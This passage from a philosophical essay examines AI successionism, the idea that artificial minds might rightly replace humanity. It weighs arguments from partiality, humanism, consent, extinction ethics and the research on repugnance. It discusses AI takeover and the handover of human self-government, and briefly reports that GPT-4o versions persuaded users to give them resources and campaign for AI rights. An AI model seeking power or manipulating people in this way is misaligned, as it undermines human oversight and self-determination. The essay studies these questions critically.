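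A racist could also appeal to a shared history and its achievements. This weakens the case for partiality to humanity less than it seems to, because caring about where one comes from isn't what makes racism objectionable. A Basque may teach his children Basque and hope that their grandchildren will speak it, but he may not deny Spaniards a hospital bed. Pugh and colleagues restrict partiality to humanity in the same way. It never reduces what we owe to other persons, and it matters only once we have given them what we owe.

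The most modest use of partiality towards humans is as a tie-breaker. If a human person and an equally impressive extraterrestrial are in a burning building and we can save only one, we may choose the human. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* also contains the bolder claim that, if forced to choose, we may save humanity rather than an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, at least up to a point, just as a woman may put her family before the greater good.

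If the bolder claim is right, we may refuse even successors who are somewhat better than we are, but "up to a point" leaves open how much better they could be before refusing them would be wrong.

Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that if moral enhancement were needed to stop a few terrorists from killing everyone, the claims of the people in danger would override any attachment to our unimproved nature. They are also unsure that their argument works. They note that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, two philosophers whose theories they draw on, doubt that partiality for humanity can make sense on such theories, and they worry that this partiality may be a form of speciesism.

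The argument also permits gradual change. Pugh and colleagues compare humanity to a person who remains the same person through overlapping stages, though the first and last may have little in common. Languages persist in the same way. Every generation of Italians could talk to its parents, all the way back to people who spoke Latin, but a Roman senator would not understand a modern Italian newspaper. People have already changed a good deal. Average IQ scores, for example, have risen over recent generations, and nobody regrets this. Partiality is therefore an argument against a sudden break, but not against a slow transformation, even one that could end with creatures nothing like us.

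Cohen might have objected. He described a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial parts, and called the scene "ghastly". But he gave little argument for this beyond the idea that we should take certain things as they come. That idea is close to Sandel's view and open to the same objections.

### Whether artificial minds could join the family

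Some people who oppose succession say that they prefer their own kind as they prefer their own relatives, and they don't appeal to a shared history or any other justification. They say they would never let anyone sterilise their relatives to make room for kinder and cleverer strangers, and they don't claim that the universe has a reason to care. This position is close to Williams's, and it has the advantage of honesty. Critics can reply that we don't endorse every strong feeling we have, since most people also want to hurt those who cross them and try not to. But hardly anyone who thinks over their love of family wants to be rid of it, which is much less true of the wish for revenge.

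But families take in new members. The replica wife has no history with the husband at first. If they spend thirty years together, raising children and nursing each other through illnesses, they will have one, and he would be wrong to treat her as a stranger because of how she began. Humans and artificial minds could build a shared history in the same way. A mind that had worked beside people for centuries, argued with them about politics and helped to cure their diseases would satisfy both of Hurka's conditions. It would have missed the early part of the story, when humans learned to speak, but immigrants and children also miss the early history of their countries.

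Dogs are not partners in our science or politics because they can't take part in them, whereas an artificial mind could. So it would be odd for Pugh and colleagues to insist that the early part of our history is what counts, even though that is how they exclude dogs. Partiality therefore gives us a reason to prefer humans to successors who appear suddenly and share no past with us, but much less reason to prefer them to artificial minds that have long been part of our history, so it passes the sharing test only for a time.

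It doesn't follow that the newcomers could then replace us. Parents who adopt a daughter come to love her as much as the son born to them, but they would not think it acceptable for him to disappear just because they still had her. In the same way, including the newcomers in "we" gives us more to keep. Shiller's argument requires humans to make way for artificial minds, and our coming to love both would be a reason against that.

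The case is harder if the humans dwindle. In a fishing village, the old families might have fewer and fewer children while people from elsewhere settle there, learn to handle the boats and sing the songs, and keep up the August procession. After a hundred years no descendant of the old families is left. Some would say that the village had survived and others that it had died. Cohen's college can be described in the same two ways, because it too can replace all its members and remain the same college. If humanity is like the college, artificial members might be able to carry it on.

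### Permitted or required

Partiality is sometimes a duty. Most people would think a mother had failed her child if she had one spare place in a lifeboat and tossed a coin to choose between her own child and a stranger's. The bond between members of a species is far weaker, and Pugh and colleagues mostly claim only that we *may* favour humanity, though they mention that on some views we must.

Most bioconservatives want more than a permission to favour our own kind. Shiller could accept such a permission with little change to his position, since he leaves open whether replacement is a duty and allows that people may have a right to human children. He would have to drop his comparison between attachment to humanity and racial bias, but he could still consistently say that those who chose artificial children were doing something better.

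The permission would still restrict what enthusiasts could do. A man who no longer cares about the house he owns jointly with his sisters may move out, but he may not have it demolished while they still love it. Similarly, people who feel no loyalty to humanity could decline to continue it themselves, but they would not be entitled to end it for everyone else. This protects humanity as long as a fair number of people want it to go on. If everyone freely lost interest, nobody's partiality would count against succession.

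Cohen's particular value could supply an objection even then, because it doesn't depend on belonging to the group. Someone who has never been to Oxford has a reason not to wreck a valuable college, and visitors from another planet, or artificial minds, would have a reason not to let humanity disappear. Artificial minds would also have particular value of their own once they existed, so Cohen's bias would rule out scrapping them for something better. But if we value existing things as Cohen describes, minds that fully shared our values would want to keep humanity in existence, even if they thought they could replace it with something better.

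## Humanists who oppose replacement without relying on a fixed human nature

Several recent critics of successionism accept that humans have always changed and will keep changing. They don't defend a particular body, lifespan or set of genes, so pointing out that people already wear glasses and take antidepressants doesn't answer them. They often worry about who would decide on a replacement and how quickly it would happen, which makes it hard to tell whether they object to replacement itself.

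A consent test can help separate these objections. An objection passes if it would still apply even with everyone's free consent. In the test case, successors who share our values have lived beside us for two hundred years. Every adult knows some of them, has heard the arguments and can refuse without penalty, and anyone who wants human children may have them. Eventually everyone accepts replacement, and people stop having human children. An objection that fails the test may still be an excellent reason to oppose what AI companies are doing now, because no such agreement exists.

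### A humanism without a blueprint

The journalist Sigal Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium for Vox, wants a new humanism to compete with successionism. She complains that defenders of humanity usually appeal to certain fixed traits and value only humans as they are now, so they think technology should cure our diseases but not augment our species. She cites Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* as an example. She objects that "human" has never been a static category. Farming changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. She agrees with the successionists that people won't look the same in a million years, and wants a way to decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse.

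A defender of fixed traits could reply that jaw size isn't one of the important traits. People with smaller jaws still begin life helpless, love their children and die. Samuel's examples show that some human traits change, but not that all the important ones do.

When successionists say that a more valuable species could take our place, Samuel asks whom it would be more valuable to. She argues that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Like Williams, she denies that there is a cosmic point of view. This is a good answer to Verdon, who appeals to the direction of the universe. But the successors would be valuable to themselves, so her argument doesn't settle whether the future should be theirs or ours. Her argument also seems to fail the consent test. If people no longer cared whether humanity continued, Samuel could hardly say that they were overlooking its value,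 because on her view that value depends on someone caring about it.

Much of her alarm is about power. She reports that several technology leaders who have embraced successionism want to escape democratic governments by founding colonies in space or privately run cities on Earth. The biologist at the symposium who hoped to merge people with AI expected only a select group to make the transition. These are strong objections to rule by a few, but they wouldn't apply to a change everyone accepted.

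In an interview with Samuel for Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls it naive humanism to think there is a blueprint for a human being and that technology takes us away from it. She says people have been changing themselves with language, tools and buildings since they climbed down from the trees. She borrows the word "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. In her view, if anything is unique about us, it is that we have to decide each morning whether to live differently or keep the promises we have made. She argues that following a blueprint would let us avoid that responsibility.

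Vallor also thinks that the older humanism was wrong to treat other living things as mere tools. Successionists present their view as the next step in correcting this mistake. She argues that their view doesn't follow, because the mistake was forgetting that humans depend on a much larger living system, not thinking that humans matter. She is right about the logic, since the fact that other living things matter doesn't imply that humans don't.

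Vallor had earlier criticised the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). She describes asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks using the word leads people to equate being human with performing tasks, and so to forget what they care about in one another. She also wrote that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. That comparison gets harder to defend as machines take on more kinds of work, but her main point doesn't depend on it, because a machine could outdo every doctor at diagnosis and still feel nothing when a patient died.

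But successors that shared our values would feel something, and they too would have to decide how to live. In the Vox interview, Vallor says she has no principled reason to think a machine mind impossible, and that her humanism leaves room for a planet with many more kinds of minds than it has today. She wants humans to share that planet, but the idea of self-making doesn't explain why they must, since it denies that we have a blueprint that could require us to continue.

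Vallor's diagnosis of why people have turned against humanity is more useful here. She thinks they are lonely, tired and afraid of the future, and have lost faith in one another as institutions and local networks of care have broken down. In her view, they mistake their hostility to humanity, a symptom of this breakdown, for an enlightened opinion. If she is right, a whole population might accept replacement in the way a depressed man might give away his house. This gives us a reason to doubt that people would accept replacement freely, but not a reason to reject it if they did.

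### Keeping the future recognisable

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that humanity may change a great deal so long as it stays recognisable. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether a future civilisation's life still resembles what Shakespeare wrote about and whether its members could still appreciate his plays. People who colonised the galaxy or abolished disease could pass, and so could people who never died, since *A Midsummer Night's Dream* has many immortal characters.

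Hoel thinks three possible futures would fail. In one, rich parents choose genes for intelligence and athletic ability rather than kindness, and their children despise everyone else. In another, people link their brains until billions of minds merge into one. In the third, people join their brains to machines to compete with AI. Hoel would rather they organised, as workers do in a union.

In the remaining future, the AI systems behave intelligently but experience nothing. Here Hoel relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules in books, and the people outside think they are talking to someone who understands them. In a 2020 survey that Hoel cites, fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers thought that the room understands Chinese. One of his readers objected that the man is just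 one part of the room, and that no one expects a single neuron to know what a brain is thinking. Even if the room doesn't understand Chinese, the example shows only that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding. Hoel himself claims only that AIs can behave intelligently without experiencing anything.

Value-sharing successors are conscious by definition, and they could easily pass Hoel's Shakespeare Test. A mind that had been jealous of a friend, or had divided its property among ungrateful children, would find plenty to relate to in the plays. The test is therefore a good way to rule out strange or unconscious successors, but it gives no reason to prefer humans to successors who resemble us.

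He also argues that our ethics stops applying once a civilisation is different enough from ours. He asks what murder could mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. But if we can't judge such a future, we can't call it a horror. Rubin's comparison between humans and lemurs had the same problem. The argument also doesn't apply to successors who share our ethics.

Only Hoel's most basic claim passes the consent test. He takes it as an axiom that being human has moral worth of its own, above happiness. If so, something valuable would be lost even if everyone had agreed to replacement. His evidence comes mainly from a visit to Pompeii, where plaster casts show people embracing and mothers sheltering their children as the volcano buried them. But much of what moves us in the casts is the mothers' love, which artificial parents might feel too.

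The reader who objected to the Chinese Room also told Hoel that humanness was the first thing we should get rid of, because our preference for present comfort over future safety is destroying other species and may destroy us. Hoel partly agrees, since he expects a human future to include racism and perhaps religious wars, but he still chooses that future because he thinks we love far more often than we kill. He may be right, but that alone is a reason to preserve love, which need not mean preserving humans.

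### Who may decide

Some opponents of successionism refuse to argue about whether humans are the best possible inhabitants of the universe. They hold that people may defend their lives, their children and their share of the world without proving that nobody else would make better use of it, just as a tenant may keep her flat without showing that she enjoys it more than the next applicant would.

These humanists also argue that successionists can't say precisely what the successors would have more of. Suppose a woman likes walking in a wood, and a salesman offers to replace it with plastic trees and mechanical birds. If she says she likes the greenness or the birdsong, he promises more of each. She may still refuse, and she may suspect that her list left something out. Naming a more general value, such as complexity, doesn't solve the problem. If the most complex universe were the best, then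 by one standard mathematical measure of complexity the best universe would be random noise.

Critics answer that plastic trees make the comparison too easy. A designer might produce a wood with giant trees, more kinds of animals and no ticks, and someone who loved woods might be delighted with it. Refusing such a wood could be foolish, but people are entitled to refuse some good offers.

A more serious reply is that if people may pursue their goals without justifying them, so may the heads of AI companies and the AIs themselves. The right would then protect whoever was strongest. To avoid this, its defenders have to add that everyone has the same right and that no one may violate another person's. But this protects humans better against force than against being outbid. They could lose their place without anyone violating their rights, for example by selling their land to richer machines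 and having fewer children each generation. The right also fails the consent test, because people can give up what they have a right to keep.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo is concerned with a future in which humans survive but no longer govern themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, reports that Scott Alexander distinguishes this idea, handoverism, from successionism. Successionists want AI to rule even at the expense of human interests, while handoverists put human interests first but think AIs with the right values might serve those interests best if in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

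In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo recalls an engineer at a leading AI company telling her that a benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone permanently. He said he did not prefer this outcome but feared that otherwise everyone would die. She asks what democracy would mean under such a ruler, when most of humanity is supposed to have consented, and how people could still be useful to one another. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) also reports her arguments that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI was still acting in their interests, and that a permanent transfer of power could stop later generations from making their own choices.

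Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles at those companies. The figure is rough, since she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks and was relying on conversations. The public seems to disagree. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover extremely unpopular. He also doubts the denial by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that he supports it.

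The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what Teslo's side would do instead of handover. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that every alternative he knows of is either worse than handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, anyone who insists on human self-government has to oppose building it.

Teslo's point about later generations passes the consent test when applied to handover, because even if everyone alive agreed to a ruler whom nobody could ever remove, their grandchildren would live under a government they had never chosen. Replacement is different because there would be no human grandchildren to govern, and each generation could decide for itself whether to have children. So the argument from self-determination is stronger against leaving our descendants comfortable and powerless than against having no descendants. This follows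 from caring about who decides, though it will seem perverse to anyone whose main concern is that humanity should continue.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres is a fierce critic of successionism, but Torres's view of extinction gives little support to the claim that humanity must continue. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them before their time. Philosophers disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

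On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also bad, because it means no more happiness, science or friendship. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took a further-loss view when he called a universal refusal to have children the greatest crime imaginable. Pro-extinctionists think humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

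Torres accepts the equivalence view, with some qualifications. To illustrate it, Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children. Humanity then dies out over 120 years. If nobody suffers and nobody dies early, an equivalence theorist has no objection. The same reasoning would apply to successors whom everyone had freely accepted, so Torres's own standard gives no reason to oppose replacement when everyone consents to it.

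Once humans were gone, nobody would be there to suffer from their absence, which is one reason for the equivalence view. But a loss doesn't always need a sufferer. If the last copy of a symphony burned in an empty house and no one ever learned of it, many people would still think something had been lost. Readers who agree have a reason to reject the equivalence view about humanity.

Even on the equivalence view, a peaceful ending might be bad for the last people. They could not console each other, as we do in ordinary disasters, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Torres cites Samuel Scheffler's argument that many activities would lose their point for us if we knew that humanity was about to end. Having successors would help some people more than others. An elderly physicist could hope that they would finish her work, but a children's doctor would still see his work lose its purpose.

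Torres campaigns against the technology industry because replacement is likely to be violent, unlike this gentle process. A violent takeover would kill more than eight billion people and, Torres argues, cause more suffering than we can begin to imagine.

In October 2026, Torres also argued that the word "successionism" understates the danger. It leaves out enthusiasts who want to become posthumans themselves, and Torres thinks their plan would end humanity too. The first step of the plan is to create or become a posthuman species, and the second is to let it replace *Homo sapiens*. Some people accept only the first step and hope humans and posthumans will coexist. Torres finds this implausible, since humans would have no function in a posthuman world and would be using up resources that the posthumans wanted.

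That is a serious risk, but Torres overstates it. People keep nature reserves on valuable land and look after grandparents who no longer work, so being useless doesn't always mean being unwanted. Posthumans who shared our values might treat us the same way, although we would be relying on their goodwill. Torres is also too quick to infer what people want from what their plans might cause, since someone can support a policy that would end humanity without wanting that result. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, who wrote that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits and that they carry risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

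Torres's better point is that people use "humanity" in different senses. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On these definitions, the last *Homo sapiens* could die without humanity going extinct. Two people might both promise to prevent human extinction but want opposite futures. A vote on replacement would mean very little unless the voters knew which definition the ballot used.

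They would also need to know whether they would survive. Some people might accept the end of biological humanity because they expected to live on as software. Torres argues that an uploaded mind would not be the person who uploaded it. Someone could make two copies and send one to France and the other to China, and a person can't be in both places at once. So the copies can't both be the original person, though perhaps a single copy could be. But people who agreed to uploading because they were sure they would survive would be taking a risk without realising it.

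### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism attracts people. He treats ideas as an evolutionary biologist might treat organisms, asking what helps them spread rather than whether they are true.

Kulveit thinks the story that AI is humanity's rightful heir appeals to people who build AI because it relieves their discomfort. Most of them know the arguments that AI could kill everyone, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will make human skills obsolete. They would like to be on the winning side, and they have grown up believing that technical progress makes life better. In this story, they are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good.

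The story can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it. People combine familiar ideas, such as that humans are cruel apes, that excluding other kinds of beings is bigoted, that AIs are our children and that no one can stop history. They repeat the combinations that bring the most relief. Kulveit expects the story to appeal most to those who work closest to advanced AI. He illustrates these ideas with quotations from Faggella, Moravec, Verdon and others. The quotations fit his account, but they don't show that uneasy engineers are more likely than calm ones to become successionists. He also notes that people can relieve the same discomfort in other ways, such as by telling themselves it is better if the good guys build AI first.

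Explaining why a belief is attractive doesn't refute it. A widow may believe that her husband died without pain because she couldn't bear to think otherwise, and still be right. One commenter pointed out that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement, and Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom. Bioconservative beliefs can be explained this way too, since it is comforting to think that one's own species is precious. Kulveit's account can weaken one kind of evidence. If people in AI companies would find successionism appealing whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is little evidence that it is true. But his account has no bearing on whether Shiller's premises are correct.

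Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and he lists some reasons in an appendix. Several are objections to haste or force. He allows that humanity might choose some kind of handover after long reflection, but says people and their institutions could first become far wiser. He also says most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity now would need force or trickery. Neither objection would apply if people freely chose a handover after two centuries of discussion.

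His appeal to our ancestors would still apply. He argues that countless generations struggled and made sacrifices to get us here, and that dying out would betray them. Even if everyone now alive agreed to die out, they could not consent on behalf of the dead. This matters, as a promise to a dying parent does, but it is hard to say how much. Our ancestors also hoped that we would worship their gods, and few people feel bound by that. Some of them might have been content with artificial heirs who remembered them.

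Kulveit's warning about ignorance also passes the consent test, because everyone could agree to replacement and still be mistaken. We don't fully understand consciousness or value, so replacing humanity might destroy something important that we had never noticed and could not get back. In the imagined case the successors are in fact conscious and share our values, but the people deciding would have to judge this from the outside. The warning is a good reason to wait, though it would weaken somewhat as people learned more.

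Kulveit also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some versions of the chatbot GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the future. Much cleverer systems, right or wrong, could presumably persuade many more people. This is a problem for Torres's example of an AI that convinces everyone with good arguments, because those people might not be able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. They could reduce the danger by debating the question without the successors' help, and by letting each new generation reopen it while there are still enough young people to change course.

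## Whether repugnance at replacement counts as evidence

People who can't tell a good argument for replacement from a merely persuasive one might rely on their feelings instead. Many people recoil from the idea of machines replacing humanity before they can say what is wrong with it. If that reaction is evidence against replacement, Shiller has to address it even if nobody can find a false premise in his argument.

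### What Kass claimed

The best-known defence of such reactions is Kass's argument against human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he adds that this isn't always for the better. But he says that in crucial cases, repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words.

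Leon Kass doubts that anyone can fully justify their horror at father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating corpses, cannibalism, rape or murder, but he doesn't think this makes the horror suspect. He puts cloning in the same category. He treats widespread horror at it as prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it, so the whole burden of proof falls on those who consider the horror mere timidity or superstition.

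Kass might mean that repugnance proves an act wrong, that it is some evidence of wrongness, or only that it shows where to look for reasons. He can't consistently treat it as proof, since he implies that people were right to get over some of their repugnances. He commits himself to the second claim when he calls repugnance prima facie evidence. But he spends much of the article looking for reasons, such as the danger to the child and the confusion of having a father who is also one's twin, and he says that we can partly put the wisdom of our horror into words.

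If repugnance only shows us where to look for reasons, it stops mattering once we have looked. *Reasons, reflection and repugnance* defends a similar view, that repugnance may alert us to the need for caution but has no authority "to end the conversation". But if repugnance is evidence, it still counts for something even when we find no reasons. A woman who smells gas in her kitchen has some evidence of a leak even if she can't find one. She can trust the smell only because it has usually gone with leaks in the past, so to treat repugnance as evidence in the same way, we need to know how reliable it has been.

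Kass's examples don't show that repugnance is reliable. We can easily say what is wrong with rape and murder, so our horror at them is little evidence that we should trust horror we can't give reasons for. Mutilating a corpse is a better example, because the dead person feels nothing and many people would condemn it even if no relative ever found out.

### The record of disgust

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks disgust has a terrible record. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she points out that people have felt disgust at Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes, and have used the feeling to justify persecuting them. She thinks people are uneasy about having animal bodies that smell, leak and decay, so they project these qualities onto a despised group and feel cleaner by comparison. She would rather base laws on harm, and she trusts indignation more than disgust because an indignant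 person claims that somebody has done wrong, and others can check that claim.

A segregationist in 1950s Alabama who shuddered at marriage between black and white people could have said, in Kass's words, that he felt at once and without argument the violation of something he held dear. Kass can reply that repugnance reveals the violation of things we "rightfully" hold dear, and that the segregationist had no right to hold racial purity dear. But then we have to know what is worth holding dear before we can trust the feeling, so we can't learn it from the feeling.

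Nussbaum's objection applies strongly to disgust at artificial minds themselves. If conscious machines lived among us and a father shuddered at the thought of his son marrying one, he would have good reason to wonder whether he was repeating an old mistake. Repugnance at replacement is different, because a grandmother could be fond of the artificial mind next door and still be horrified that no more babies would be born. If disgust comes from unease about our bodies, as Nussbaum argues, it might turn people against humanity. Moravec, who wanted to keep the pattern of a person and called the rest "jelly", fits her description better than Kass does.

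It's also hard to learn much from the fact that repugnance often fades. People have grown used to in vitro fertilisation, and most think this is good. But slave traders presumably grew used to their work too. Kass quotes a character in Dostoevsky who says that man gets used to everything, and Kass is right that getting used to something doesn't make it acceptable.

### Reflecting on repugnance

Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, recommend neither obeying repugnance nor dismissing it. They point out that philosophers routinely rely on intuitions. In an argument about abortion, for example, Judith Jarvis Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs the use of their kidneys for nine months. She relies on their sense that it would be outrageous to say they had a duty to stay connected.

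Roache and Clarke think an intuition deserves more suspicion if it conflicts with a person's deeper beliefs, is hard to defend or put into words, or concerns something far from everyday life. They also describe two biases that could distort feelings about enhancement. People judge an outcome more likely if examples come easily to mind, and almost everyone has heard of *Brave New World*, while few can name a novel in which enhanced and unenhanced people live happily together. People also tend to think an outcome is riskier if they dislike it. Films about murderous robots might affect feelings about AI in the same way.

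These biases affect predictions, so they can't explain repugnance at a succession that someone already accepts would be peaceful. The warning signs are more relevant, but difficulty putting an intuition into words counts against it only if Kass is wrong to expect our deepest values to be hard to express. Distance from everyday life is a better sign, and it counts just as much against the intuition that a galaxy full of blissful machines would be wonderful.

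As a remedy, Roache and Clarke propose reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting intuitions and principles to each other until they fit. They revise Kass's slogan to claim that there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance".

Some conservatives worry that examining a taboo will destroy it. In *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics* (The New Atlantis), Yuval Levin describes taboos as guarding the borders between human beings, beasts and gods. In a passage that Roache and Clarke quote, he says a taboo loses its authority once people start tallying its pros and cons in public. He still concludes that conservatives in a democracy have to argue their case. Roache and Clarke agree, because repugnance fades with habit, and people who refuse to give reasons will lose the debate as it fades. This advice is even better for opponents of AI succession, because successionists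 already discuss the idea openly and silence would not protect any taboo.

### Whether disgust hardens moral judgement

Psychologists have studied whether people judge others more harshly when something unrelated disgusts them. If a bad smell could turn mild disapproval into condemnation, we would have reason to distrust moral reactions that come with disgust.

Early experiments suggested that disgust could make moral judgments harsher. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes one in which researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at certain words. The participants then judged misdeeds more severely if the descriptions contained those words. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet punch or water, and asked them to rate how wrong six acts were, including shoplifting, taking bribes and eating one's own dead dog. Those who drank the bitter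 mixture judged the acts more harshly, with an average rating 1.09 standard deviations above the water group's. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large.

Later work mostly failed to confirm this. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined eleven repetitions of the drink experiment, with 1,137 participants in total. The average effects were smaller than in the original, and none was clearly different from zero. In one analysis, the bitter drink led to harsher ratings than water did, but not harsher than punch did, which is hard to explain by disgust. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two more large studies, with 1,412 participants in total, in which disgust did not directly make people's moral judgments harsher.

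In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) analysed 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect fell to −0.01. Any remaining effect may not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

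A newer analysis looks more favourable to the original idea. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, found an effect of 0.40 across 101 studies, but they left out unpublished work, and nearly half of their studies only compared people's answers to different questions. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how strict they are, using data from more than 72,000 people. This can't show that disgust causes strictness, since strict people may simply notice more dirt and bad manners. In the experiments that Salvo and colleagues included, the average effect was 0.30, but it was about zero when the disgust was not directed at anyone and participants were judging other people.

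These results help Kass a little, because they weaken the suspicion that passing nausea easily produces moral condemnation. They don't test his main claim, which is about horror at the act itself rather than disgust at a bad taste. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* is more of a problem for him. Its participants associated disgust mostly with signs of infection, even when someone was doing good, such as a nurse changing an old patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated infection from immorality, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. An artificial mind carries no germs, so people's feelings about AI succession may be closer to grief or dread than to disgust. If so, the reliability of disgust would be a poor guide to how far we should trust those feelings.

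### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. They then asked 1,251 British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people, and one that killed everyone. A large majority ranked these in that order, from best to worst. They asked this majority whether the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from zero to 80. Someone who says yes thinks extinction is uniquely bad, for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

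When Schubert and colleagues asked British participants whether human extinction would be uniquely bad, only 23 per cent said yes. The figure rose to 47 per cent when the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody, the version closest to a peaceful succession. In an American sample, the rise was only from 19 to 29 per cent and could have been due to chance. When British participants were told that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long and happy future, 77 per cent called extinction uniquely bad.

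People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. This counts against the view that horror at extinction is a gut reaction that careful thought removes. But it supports bioconservatives less than it seems to, because the promise of a happy future made a large difference to participants' answers, and successors could have a happy future too. Participants did not have that option in the version with the happy future, because extinction there also meant the loss of all human knowledge and culture.

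In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66 and 70 per cent of their American and Chinese participants thought it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. Between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. A clear majority therefore objected to extinction, but the objection was less widespread than the near-universal horror people feel at cannibalism. Americans also ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight public priorities, behind better schools and less homelessness.

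The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. In a peaceful succession, nobody would die early, and the successors could carry on much of the progress. The duty to future generations might still be a reason against it, but only if people owe it to future humans to bring them into existence.

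Recent polls on AI cover related worries, but someone could have any of these worries without objecting to kind, conscious successors who harmed nobody. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if developed without proper safeguards.

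The poll closest to Kass's concerns is the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). About 59 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 64 per cent that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. But 66 per cent also agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and only 40 per cent that it would let us control nature in ways we shouldn't. Many people evidently worry about blurring the line between human and non-human without objecting to control over nature, which Sandel thought was the deeper problem.

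### Fear of death and distrust

Someone who recoils from replacement may be reacting to the suffering or death they imagine it would involve. Most participants in Coleman and colleagues' research imagined extinction as a catastrophe that killed everyone with great suffering. On average, though, participants still thought extinction was bad when it involved no suffering. And if a reader finds it terrible to imagine the last human dying peacefully of old age in the year 3000, fear for their own life doesn't explain that reaction.

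Distrust of the person proposing replacement is harder to separate from repugnance at the proposal itself. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' trust in AI remains low. When a billionaire says that machines should inherit the Earth, listeners may reasonably suspect that he expects to profit or to be spared. One way to test this is to imagine a village doctor with nothing to gain making the same proposal. If the horror disappears, it was a reaction to the billionaire. That reaction may have been sensible, and would be a good reason not to let him decide, but it has no bearing on whether the proposal is wrong.

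Many people also don't believe that a machine could feel anything. A woman who pictures machines that feel nothing in the house where her grandchildren should have lived is right to be horrified, but she isn't picturing successors who share our values. Researchers could separate these reactions by adapting the method of Schubert and colleagues, describing the same peaceful end of humanity to every participant and varying only who proposed it and whether the successors were conscious.

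### Whether evolution explains the reaction away

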